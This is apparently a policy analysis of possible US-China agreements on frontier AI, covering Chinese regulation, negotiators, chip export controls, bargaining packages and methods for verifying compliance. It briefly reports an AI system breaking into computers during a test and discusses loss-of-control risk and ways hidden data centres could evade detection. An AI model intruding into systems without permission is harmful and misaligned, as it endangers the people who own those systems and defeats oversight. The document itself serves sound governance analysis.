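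Other binding rules deal with more ordinary harms. One set covers AI services that imitate human companions. It forbids virtual partners for children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. China also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but this created no new binding duties for developers. The Safety Governance Framework, where officials discuss the gravest risks most fully, is voluntary, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks it may preview later standards and regulations. Lu describes China's requirements for the models themselves as modest.

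New standards for AI agents could change this. The standards committee's report on agents concentrated on operational problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also included limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene in a running system. It proposed eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. The security services are also paying attention to agents. In March 2026, after the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about flaws in OpenClaw, a popular agent program, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the phrase drew more than a million views on one social network.

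In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety teams. Scott Singer of Carnegie saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading developers in China and the United States. The China Media Project welcomes the hope of consensus but says the Communist Party's plans for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. A company might sincerely want to delay a model that the state wants released.

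Only five of the ten leading Chinese model developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke cites. The other five may have tested their models privately, but outsiders cannot tell. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has invited companies to register their models for its safety tests. The think tank that ranked loss of control so low also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

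AI safety work in China shows signs of improvement. Chinese researchers published about 60 percent more papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and ByteDance has set up a new safety department, according to Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter. But in May the same newsletter reported Concordia AI's finding that safeguards against misuse of frontier models were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

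On this evidence, Beijing cares about misuse and is beginning to regulate what agents can do. It would probably agree to compare tests for biological or cyber dangers, and might eventually accept a common requirement to run them. There is much less evidence that it would slow its companies down for fear of losing control of AI, since none of these measures caps how capable a model may become. A mandatory loss-of-control test that could block a model's release would be far stronger evidence of that willingness than another speech. If Beijing introduced one before 2029, the next president would have good reason to ask for more than a dialogue.

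### Who would negotiate

Even a Chinese leadership that wanted limits would have trouble choosing someone to negotiate them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the US and Chinese governments, argues that few people have both the knowledge to test frontier models and political authority. China has no single agency that can assess the risks of a frontier model and also decide what to do about them.

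| Chinese body | What it can do | What limits it in AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represent China and propose general principles | Lacks technical staff and the rank to direct other agencies |
| Ministry of Commerce | Use export controls and other trade tools | Higher-ranking bodies can step in on strategic technology |
| Cyberspace Administration | Clear AI services for public use | Does not specialise in frontier risks |
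| National Development and Reform Commission | Plan investment in AI and data centres | Concentrates on industry at home, not on model safety |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Enforce network security and gather intelligence | Usually stay out of sight in diplomacy |
| People's Liberation Army | Assess and adopt AI for military use | Works through a separate chain of command |
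| Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes | Study and test advanced models | Have no authority to negotiate |

Responsibility for AI in Beijing is divided partly because frontier AI affects economic growth, censorship, policing and war, each of which already has a ministry. Xi has also kept it divided deliberately. According to the Asia Society study, he has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders since the 2022 party congress and has avoided putting all of AI under one of them. He Lifeng handles trade talks with Washington, while Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration and may influence Xi's view of AI's dangers more than anyone the Americans meet.

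The diplomats who led for China in Geneva therefore could not have committed the regulators or the army to anything. He Lifeng has more influence, but he does not control the security services either. The study does not draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow that only Xi could approve a limit on frontier AI and make every agency respect it. That would help a US president who had persuaded Xi, but lower-ranking officials would have little freedom to explore a compromise first.

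Talks on military AI would need yet another set of negotiators. According to Global Times (2026), US and Chinese officers discussed crisis communication in Washington in early November and maritime safety in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Its account does not mention AI. If Trump and Xi did agree to keep humans in military decisions, someone would have to bring these officers together with people who understand AI models.

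China has no obvious leader for the technical side of talks. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies and does not itself test models. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, so it would be awkward for US officials to work with its scientists.

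Washington has much the same weakness. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other civilian agency, but companies give it access voluntarily and it cannot block a release. Bessent leads the talks, but his Treasury Department has few AI specialists. The United States also replaces most of its senior officials when a new president takes office.

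The Asia Society study estimates that building workable technical and political channels will take at least one to two years. It predicts that talks would start with cyber and biological misuse and reach loss of control over AI only in the most optimistic case. If serious talks began in late 2026, the channels might therefore be starting to work as Trump's officials prepared to leave. The next president could save time by keeping some of the technical staff and by appointing one person with enough authority to speak for the whole government, which might push Beijing to do the same.

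### Settling with Trump or waiting for his successor

Xi will probably still lead China in January 2029. The Communist Party holds a congress every five years, and the next is due in autumn 2027. The party has no formal limit on how long its leader may serve, and in 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor, so he will most likely get a fourth term as party leader, lasting until 2032. He would then have heard proposals on AI from Biden, Trump and the next president.

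Xi's negotiators may change. He Lifeng will be 72 at the congress, and senior leaders have customarily retired at 68. Xi has made exceptions, most visibly for Wang Yi in 2022, but a new American team in 2029 could easily face new Chinese counterparts. The congress's effect on Beijing's willingness to bargain is harder to predict. Xi would probably like calm relations with Washington in the months before it, and he would not want to appear to accept American limits on Chinese technology. Both considerations favour talks that commit him to very little.

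Beijing has strong reasons to do business with Trump while it can. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping a spiral of new export controls. Xi broke with nearly five decades of precedent to welcome Trump at the airport in Shenzhen. Trump has also been willing to bargain over national security. According to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, he held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion before the September summit and called it a "very good negotiating chip". Rubio and most of the Democratic candidates would probably not describe arms for Taiwan that way.

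Beijing may have concluded that a personal understanding with Trump is useful but doesn't reliably stop his officials from acting against Chinese interests. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's defeat in the midterm elections had not altered his basic approach to China. But the departments run by Bessent and Rubio, who both sat beside Trump when he met Xi, helped draft the November chip restrictions.

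Beijing has reason to doubt that a US promise on AI would outlast the president who made it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but he must leave office in January 2029. Chinese leaders saw the AI talks lapse when Biden left, and they saw Trump abandon the Iran nuclear agreement that China had helped to negotiate. Beijing will therefore probably look for benefits it can collect before 2029, such as chip deliveries or tariff cuts, and discount promises that a later president would have to keep.

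Xi seems to want the broader relationship to last longer than that. According to a report republished by Fudan University, he said in May that the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" he had agreed with Trump would guide the two countries for "the next three years and beyond". Three years from May 2026 would run a few months into the next presidency. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Chinese diplomats could present that plan to a new president as an existing commitment, though it would not be binding.

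Trump is not asking for limits on frontier AI, so Beijing has little need to choose between him and his successor on that subject. It can negotiate with him over chips and tariffs now and leave the harder subject of AI limits until an American president raises it. Waiting might improve Beijing's position, because a president who had promised voters an international agreement would need Chinese consent, and Xi could demand larger concessions in return than Trump would have reason to make.

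Waiting is also risky for China, because the next president might cut off its chip supply before proposing anything. If Chinese companies still depend heavily on American chips in 2029, Xi will have a reason to listen to a proposal for limits. Otherwise, a president will need to persuade him that the danger is real or offer him something other than chips.

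## What each side would have to offer

Beijing asks most often for chips, but the two governments could also trade warnings, technical knowledge and restraint. The concessions that are easiest to offer would change little about how companies build frontier AI, and any that slowed its development would hurt somebody powerful in Washington or Beijing.

| Item | What each side gives up | Who gains | Who could block it |
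|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Some secrecy about accidents and how it finds out about them | Both | Intelligence agencies and AI companies |
| Shared methods for testing models | Some knowledge of how its experts find dangerous abilities | Both | Security officials |
| Security of model weights | Some of its chances to copy the other's models | Mainly American companies | Spy agencies |
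| Measures against criminals and terrorists | Some intelligence about suspects | Both | Police and intelligence agencies |
| Human control of nuclear and major military decisions | Little on nuclear weapons, more on other weapons | Both | Armed forces |
| Holding back dangerous open-weight models | China loses foreign users, and the US changes its policy of encouraging open models | Likely victims of misuse everywhere | Chinese developers, and supporters of open models in both countries |
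| Limits on large training runs or on AI that improves AI | Speed | Everyone, if the danger is real | American AI companies and investors, Chinese planners, both armed forces |
| Relief from export controls | The US loses part of its lead in computing power | Chinese developers and American chip companies | Congress, and officials in Beijing who want self-reliance |

Kimmel asked 13 specialists to score 12 possible topics for official talks by feasibility and value. The seven former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The other six, who work on AI safety or in unofficial talks, were more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were nuclear risk, controls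 on biological dangers, misuse by non-state groups, and AI help with weapons of mass destruction. He found most of the 13 through his own contacts, so the scores are only a rough guide.

### Warnings, tests and security

The main difficulty with incident notification is the threshold. Officials will spend their time on trivial faults if it is too low, and will send warnings only after the damage is done if it is too high. American lawmakers face the same choice with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would make companies report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face intrusion began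 during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. A threshold based on effects would work better. It could cover any case in which an AI system enters computers in the other country without permission, whatever its developers were doing at the time.

Both governments have some experience with AI testing that they could share. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points to evaluation work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and to the chatbot assessments that China's internet regulator supervises. He thinks the two countries could eventually approve common standards for accepting such assessments. Singer would keep specialist knowledge, especially of biology, out of the exchange because it could increase the risks that the tests are meant to find. He also wants the US government to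 consult AI companies so that officials don't accidentally reveal trade secrets.

Anyone who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, has the model. American companies would gain most from better protection because their weights are the most valuable. A mutual promise not to steal weights would probably fail for the same reason as the 2015 promise on trade secrets, which depended on each government's "intent" when neither trusted the other to judge it. Sharing defences against criminal gangs would be more realistic, although spy agencies might object because a defence that keeps a gang out of a laboratory may also keep spies out. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Washington's chip rule of November 2026 removed an export control on model weights, part of a Biden-era package that the government had never enforced.

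The two governments' interests partly overlap on criminal and terrorist misuse. They could warn each other about particular groups or agree on which requests a model should refuse. But many dangerous uses of AI, including attacks on software flaws that nobody else has found, are also useful to armies and spies. Werbach doubts that either government would give up its own ability to use AI for these purposes. Any agreement would therefore have to restrict what others do with AI without restricting the two governments themselves.

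Washington could also offer China access to American models for cyber defence. Anthropic has let organisations use its Mythos model to find weaknesses in their own systems. The programme covered 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. According to Brookings, Anthropic included no Chinese institutions, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks and power companies would be safer with such a tool, but Chinese hackers could use it too. Triolo calls the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington.

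A promise of human control over nuclear weapons would require no new concession, because both governments affirmed it in Lima. Extending it to all major military operations, as Bessent says the leaders did in Shenzhen, could require one. Both armed forces would resist a definition that covered missile defence, for example, where a person may react too slowly. They might accept a short list of decisions that a human must always make, such as launching a nuclear weapon or attacking the other side's command systems.

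### Open models and large training runs

A promise to hold back dangerous open-weight models is one of the most valuable things China could offer. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it or keep its safeguards in place. In November, Bessent told CNBC that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. But nearly all Chinese models are open, so China would give up more than the United States. Washington is also in a weak position to ask, because it places no restrictions on American open models and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them.

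A fairer version would let developers in both countries publish any model unless it failed agreed tests for help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. This would still allow most open models, which might reassure Chinese officials who promote them to developing countries. Werbach also suggests joint research into kill switches or digital fingerprints that would let investigators trace a misused model.

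Limits on the largest training runs would slow frontier AI development more directly. Kimmel describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He considers it unrealistic because China hesitates to offer the openness and restraint that arms control requires.

Limits on AI that improves AI would be even harder to write, since programmers already use AI to help build software. Governments would have to decide how much of the work a machine may do before the limit applies. Congress may provide a starting point. Lori Trahan is reworking her frontier AI bill to require developers to disclose "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and submit to audits of it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead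 without her Republican co-author. If the bill passed, the next president could show Beijing a definition that American companies already had to follow.

### The chip rules as they stand

The Trump administration loosened the chip controls in January 2026 and tightened them in November. Until January, the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. It now considers each application separately.

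*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets conditions for selling advanced chips to China. The seller must show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer for chips. It may send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The US government also collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips, made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, pass through the United States on their way to China. None of the conditions concerns how the buyer tests or releases its AI models.

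Chinese companies have received far fewer chips than Washington approved. Lau and colleagues report that Washington had approved nearly 900,000 chips by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but that none had shipped by then. Shipments began later, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in its third quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips and had no plans to resume.

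Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders" from China, which he said was trying to build its own chips. But orders were weak partly by Beijing's choice. According to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Chinese companies, meanwhile, faced growing demand for computing power.

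The November rule dealt with a different source of supply, the data centres outside China where Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips they could not buy. It requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that amount at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to get a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, if a data centre starts using them for Chinese customers.

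The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of smuggling. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Beijing had kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington was willing to sell, yet Lau said losing rented ones would hurt. Rented computing power may therefore be worth more to China than another batch of H200s.

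The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export. The department had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

### What Congress may take off the table

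Congressional leaders have agreed to add three bills on chips to the annual defence bill. The last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December, Eastland reported the next day in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to vote, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200, to China. It would also stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres.
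- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then impose the controls on foreign companies directly.

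The AI Overwatch Act could limit what the next president can offer China, but reporters differ on how long its ban on Blackwell-class chips would last. Eastland says at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent. An 18-month ban that began this winter could expire in mid-2028, before the next president takes office. If the ban were permanent, the president would have to persuade Congress to change the law before offering such chips to Beijing.

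As introduced, the act also gave Congress a say over individual sales. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to notify committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and that Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto that resolution, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. Even so, the waiting period would cause a public argument over each large sale.

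The politics have shifted quickly. In 2025 Congress dropped a milder measure that would have given American customers priority for AI chips, after the White House opposed it. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the activist Laura Loomer attacked the AI Overwatch Act, partly because Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat, might use it to approve sales to China if he became Speaker. Jeffries is now due to become Speaker in January 2027 and wants the restrictions to pass. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the White House had contributed provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act but had not endorsed any of the three bills.

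### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" exchange, the United States would relax its export controls and China would promise stronger AI safety measures. For example, China might get more powerful chips and agree to restrict its open-weight models.

Singer says Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. He argues for talks on the grounds that extreme risks threaten both countries, so managing them serves China's own interests. If that is right, the United States would be making concessions for something China ought to do anyway. Those concessions would also make Chinese AI more capable, which could increase the danger. The Geneva meeting also showed that Chinese negotiators have less reason to discuss anything else once chips are available.

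These are strong arguments against rewarding China for testing its models. They are weaker against rewarding restraint that China would not choose alone, such as keeping a popular model off the internet or accepting a limit on training. A shared interest in safety does not make every safety measure worthwhile for Beijing. Washington has also agreed to sell H200s under the January rule for a 25 percent tariff, without asking for any safety measures. If it is willing to sell a chip anyway, it loses nothing by also asking for a safety commitment. This argument applies only to chips that Washington already considers safe to sell, so it does not support offering Blackwells.

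Even in a fair exchange, the United States would find its side hard to reverse. A chip that reaches a Chinese data centre can keep working for years, and the Commerce Department cannot recall it. A Chinese developer could stop running safety tests the day after the chips arrived. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are roughly 800 times the number that triggers the November licensing requirement. If Beijing accepted them under a safety agreement that later collapsed, Washington could refuse to send more but would not get those back. They would lose value only gradually, as better chips appeared.

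Beijing would have to change how its companies behave in return for future chip deliveries, which Washington could cancel at any time. The administration loosened its rules in January and tightened them ten months later, so Chinese officials would want the chips first. American officials would want to see the safety measures before sending them.

Renting out computing power would be the easiest form of relief for Washington to take back, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer within hours. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department will consider applications under the November rule case by case, so a president already has a way to approve such access. But Beijing would find the offer less attractive because access is so easy to cut off, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban remote access as well as sales, could prevent a president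 from offering it for the best chips.

### A package of notification and testing, with no chips

In the simplest package, both governments would require their largest AI companies to report serious incidents. Each would warn the other, perhaps within a day, if an AI system had entered computers in the other country or threatened critical infrastructure. They would also require developers to test frontier models before release for biological dangers, cyberattacks and loss of control. The two governments would exchange the test methods and a summary of the results.

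Washington might have to make the larger change. Beijing could add the new tests to the security assessment it already requires, but a president would probably need Congress to make testing compulsory for American companies. AI companies would resist the cost and delay, and intelligence agencies would worry about what a warning might reveal.

Chinese objectors would complain that their country was helping to reduce American fears without getting any relief from export controls. The Ministry of State Security might also dislike telling a rival about accidents in Chinese laboratories. But neither country's companies would have to stop building anything, so both governments would have to concede much less than under a limit.

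The package would need little verification. If an AI system broke into an American hospital's computer network, the hospital would probably notice, and US officials could see whether they had received a warning from China. Americans can also download Chinese open-weight models and run the agreed tests themselves. Chinese experts cannot do the same with closed American models, so Beijing might reasonably ask for more detailed test results in return.

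A president who takes office in 2029 could achieve most of this package, and Trump could start on it sooner. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. The package would go further by requiring companies to test their systems and report accidents, but companies that did so could keep building more capable systems.

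### A package of equal limits on the largest projects

Equal limits would place the same restriction on each country's most ambitious AI projects, but the two governments would first have to decide what "equal" means. Suppose the largest American training run uses ten units of computing power and the largest Chinese run uses three. A ceiling of ten would immediately stop American companies from making their runs larger, but would let Chinese companies more than triple theirs. If both countries instead froze their largest runs at the present size, Chinese companies would have to accept staying behind.

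Beijing would therefore prefer a ceiling, and Washington a freeze. They might compromise on a ceiling well above both countries' present projects, say at 30 units, so that neither had to stop immediately. Each government could tell its critics that its companies still had room to grow. But models might become dangerous before anyone reached the ceiling, especially because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computing power. The governments could lower the ceiling over time or require a model to pass certain tests before its developer may train a larger one.

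American AI companies and their investors would be the most powerful opponents in Washington, because they have spent enormous sums on data centres expecting larger models. The armed forces would want exemptions for secret projects, which would make the agreement nearly worthless to China. Opponents such as Dodge and Hochberg would expect China to cheat. In Beijing, economic planners and the People's Liberation Army would ask why China should stop before it had caught up.

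At a minimum, each government would have to know where the other's largest groups of AI chips were and be able to confirm that nobody was using them for a forbidden training run. It would also need reasonable confidence that the other had no large hidden data centre. A limit on using AI to improve AI would require inspectors to know what kind of work the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

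This package would do the most to slow frontier AI development but has the least political support. In one respect, it would be easier to defend in Washington than a chip deal, because the United States would not be giving China any technology. A president might therefore find it easier to ask American companies to stop at the same limit as Chinese ones than to sell China more chips, provided the limit did not let China catch up.

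### A package of phased chip relief

Under phased relief, the United States would ease its chip restrictions a little at a time, each time in return for safety commitments from China, so that neither side had to risk much at once. The governments might do this in three stages.

| Stage | China's step | American step | If China stops complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requires agreed safety tests before release | Lets Chinese companies rent a fixed amount of computing power in third countries | Data centres end the access |
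| 2 | Keeps back the weights of models that fail the tests | Licenses a fixed number of H200-class chips each quarter | Washington stops the next shipment, but China keeps the earlier ones |
| 3 | Accepts the same limit on large training runs as the United States | Licenses more chips, mainly for running existing models | Washington stops shipments and ends its own limit |

If the United States started by renting computing power to Chinese companies, it would have time to see whether China kept its commitments before any chips went to China. The amount of computing power would have to be large enough to interest those companies but small enough for Congress to tolerate.

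Congress would be the main obstacle, given the pending bills and the Nvidia affair. Nvidia would have a strong interest in the deal. The bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), although the company said demand elsewhere would make up for the loss. But a president would be unlikely to want Nvidia to be the deal's most visible supporter.

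Some officials in Beijing might object just as strongly. The government has already restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and this package would increase that dependence and place new obligations on China. It would also give Washington repeated chances to threaten China's chip supply, and Chinese chipmakers would lose customers. Xi might accept the deal if China's own chips had fallen far short by 2029, but he would probably want something better than the H200, which will be old by then.

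American officials would have to confirm each Chinese step before approving the next delivery, and they would need to know where the chips were and who was using them. Rented chips are easier to monitor because the data centre's operator knows who its customers are. Stage 3 would need all the checking that equal limits require, so it may be out of reach even if the first two stages succeed. Those two might still be worthwhile on their own if they led Chinese developers to withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

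### Links to trade and Taiwan

The governments could keep the package that excludes chips separate from trade, and they would have good reason to, because the trade relationship is fragile. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, notes that the current truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If a warning system for AI accidents were part of a trade agreement, a dispute over soya beans, for example, could shut it down.

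Relief from chip export controls cannot be kept separate in the same way, because China already treats them as a trade dispute. Kimmel would leave the controls to the officials who already discuss them in economic talks. A president who wanted phased relief could still have trade officials handle the licences and AI specialists judge the safety steps, while the White House decided when those steps justified granting licences.

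Tariff cuts might be a better offer than chips. The two governments have proposed reducing tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from each other, none of them in strategic industries. Lower tariffs on Chinese consumer goods would not give Chinese developers any computing power, and Washington could restore the tariffs if Beijing broke its promise. American shoppers would benefit too. But Beijing might not value lower tariffs on its exports enough to restrain its AI companies, and it may expect to win the same cuts in ordinary trade talks. Tariff cuts could probably help persuade Beijing to accept testing or restraint on open-weight models, but they seem unlikely to persuade it to limit training.

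The president should keep Taiwan out of the bargain. Beijing might ask for fewer American arms sales to the island, and Trump has called one arms package a negotiating chip. But a president who traded Taiwan's defence for promises about AI would face a revolt in Congress and would tie a new, uncertain agreement to the most dangerous dispute between the two countries.

A dispute over Taiwan could wreck the agreement even if the text never mentions Taiwan. When Beijing cancelled the maritime talks over Pelosi's visit in 2022, it also suspended unrelated talks on climate change and law enforcement. The two governments could at least agree in advance to keep the incident channel open during any other dispute. Beijing might refuse, because it suspends talks to show anger. But the channel would be most needed during a Taiwan crisis, when an AI system's unplanned attack on a military network would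 be easiest to mistake for the start of a war.

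## Whether each side could check the other's compliance

How much verification an agreement needs depends on what the two countries promise. A channel for communicating about incidents needs almost none, while a limit on training frontier models would require each country to find out what the other's AI chips are computing without learning the secrets of the companies that own them.

In the fullest study of the problem, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that each country first declares its large data centres and what they do. The study is a working paper from the US research organisation RAND and had not been through formal peer review when it appeared. It divides the other country's job into four checks:

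- the declared work happened as described
- that work obeyed the agreed rule
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work
- no large data centre is missing from the declaration

Narrower promises require fewer checks. If a country agreed to cap the number of chips it owns, the other side would need to establish only how many it has, because the cap doesn't restrict how they are used.

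| Promise | What the other side must find out | Could it do so today? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of serious incidents | Whether a warning came | Yes, if it notices the incident |
| Test models before release | Whether the tested model is the released one, and whether the result is genuine | Mostly for open-weight models, much less for closed ones |
| Own no more than a set number of chips | Whether there are hidden chips | Partly |
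| Train nothing above a set size | All four checks | Not with confidence |
| Limit AI that improves AI | All four checks, and the purpose of the work | No |

### The size of what inspectors would be looking for

Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that a chip performs. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice. With 100,000 chips, the run takes

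5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

Those chips would draw about 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. Anyone secretly using only 10,000 chips would need almost four years to do the same work. If the limit were this high, inspectors could focus on very large sites.

Several proposals set the limit much lower. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight plans for controlling AI hardware and found four that specify a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. In the example, 1,000 chips would reach that limit in about a month, and 100 would take about 290 days.

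The draft treaty therefore has to control very small groups of chips. It would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. That many chips would take about five years to reach the ceiling. The draft sets its limit low because smaller models might be dangerous, but this makes the limit far harder to check than one that affected only the largest projects.

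### Counting chips and finding data centres

To count chips, inspectors would record each one's identity at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and later visit a random sample of data centres to confirm that the chips were where their owners said they were. The method is practical because so few companies make the essential parts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

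The main gap is the chips that companies have already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as the example run uses. Chinese companies holding smuggled chips would have an extra reason not to declare them, so an agreement might need an amnesty. Inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories.

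A register of chips would reveal few commercial secrets. It could also serve as a list of military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. No worldwide register exists, though the Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it, would start something similar for American chips sent abroad.

Satellites could help find undeclared data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or water chillers that are unusually large for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites would be harder to spot. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

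This method has had one public test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to find data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better than one researcher using public images, but the program was not searching for deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult.

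Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so a steady load only identifies sites worth inspecting. The records also belong to power companies, which a cheating government could order to falsify the figures. Satellite surveillance is the method most ready for use, because the satellites are already in orbit, need nobody's permission and reveal nothing about a company's models. However, it cannot show what a data centre is doing.

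### Seeing what the chips are doing

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, check their identities and install cameras that show signs of tampering. They could also visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Host officials would accompany them to protect secrets. No agreement provides for inspections at AI data centres, and American companies would dislike having Chinese officials near their most valuable models. Baker and colleagues suggest that a neutral body, or a national office that hires citizens of third countries, might avoid this problem.

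An inspector cannot tell by looking at the machines whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Telling the two apart requires a record of the chips' activity.

The chips themselves could log their work. A feature called secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software, which could keep the log and sign it cryptographically. This would give the clearest view of any method, but only if the security features were sound. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Each government would also have to trust security features designed in the other's country, whether in California or at Huawei. If someone found a flaw later, owners might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

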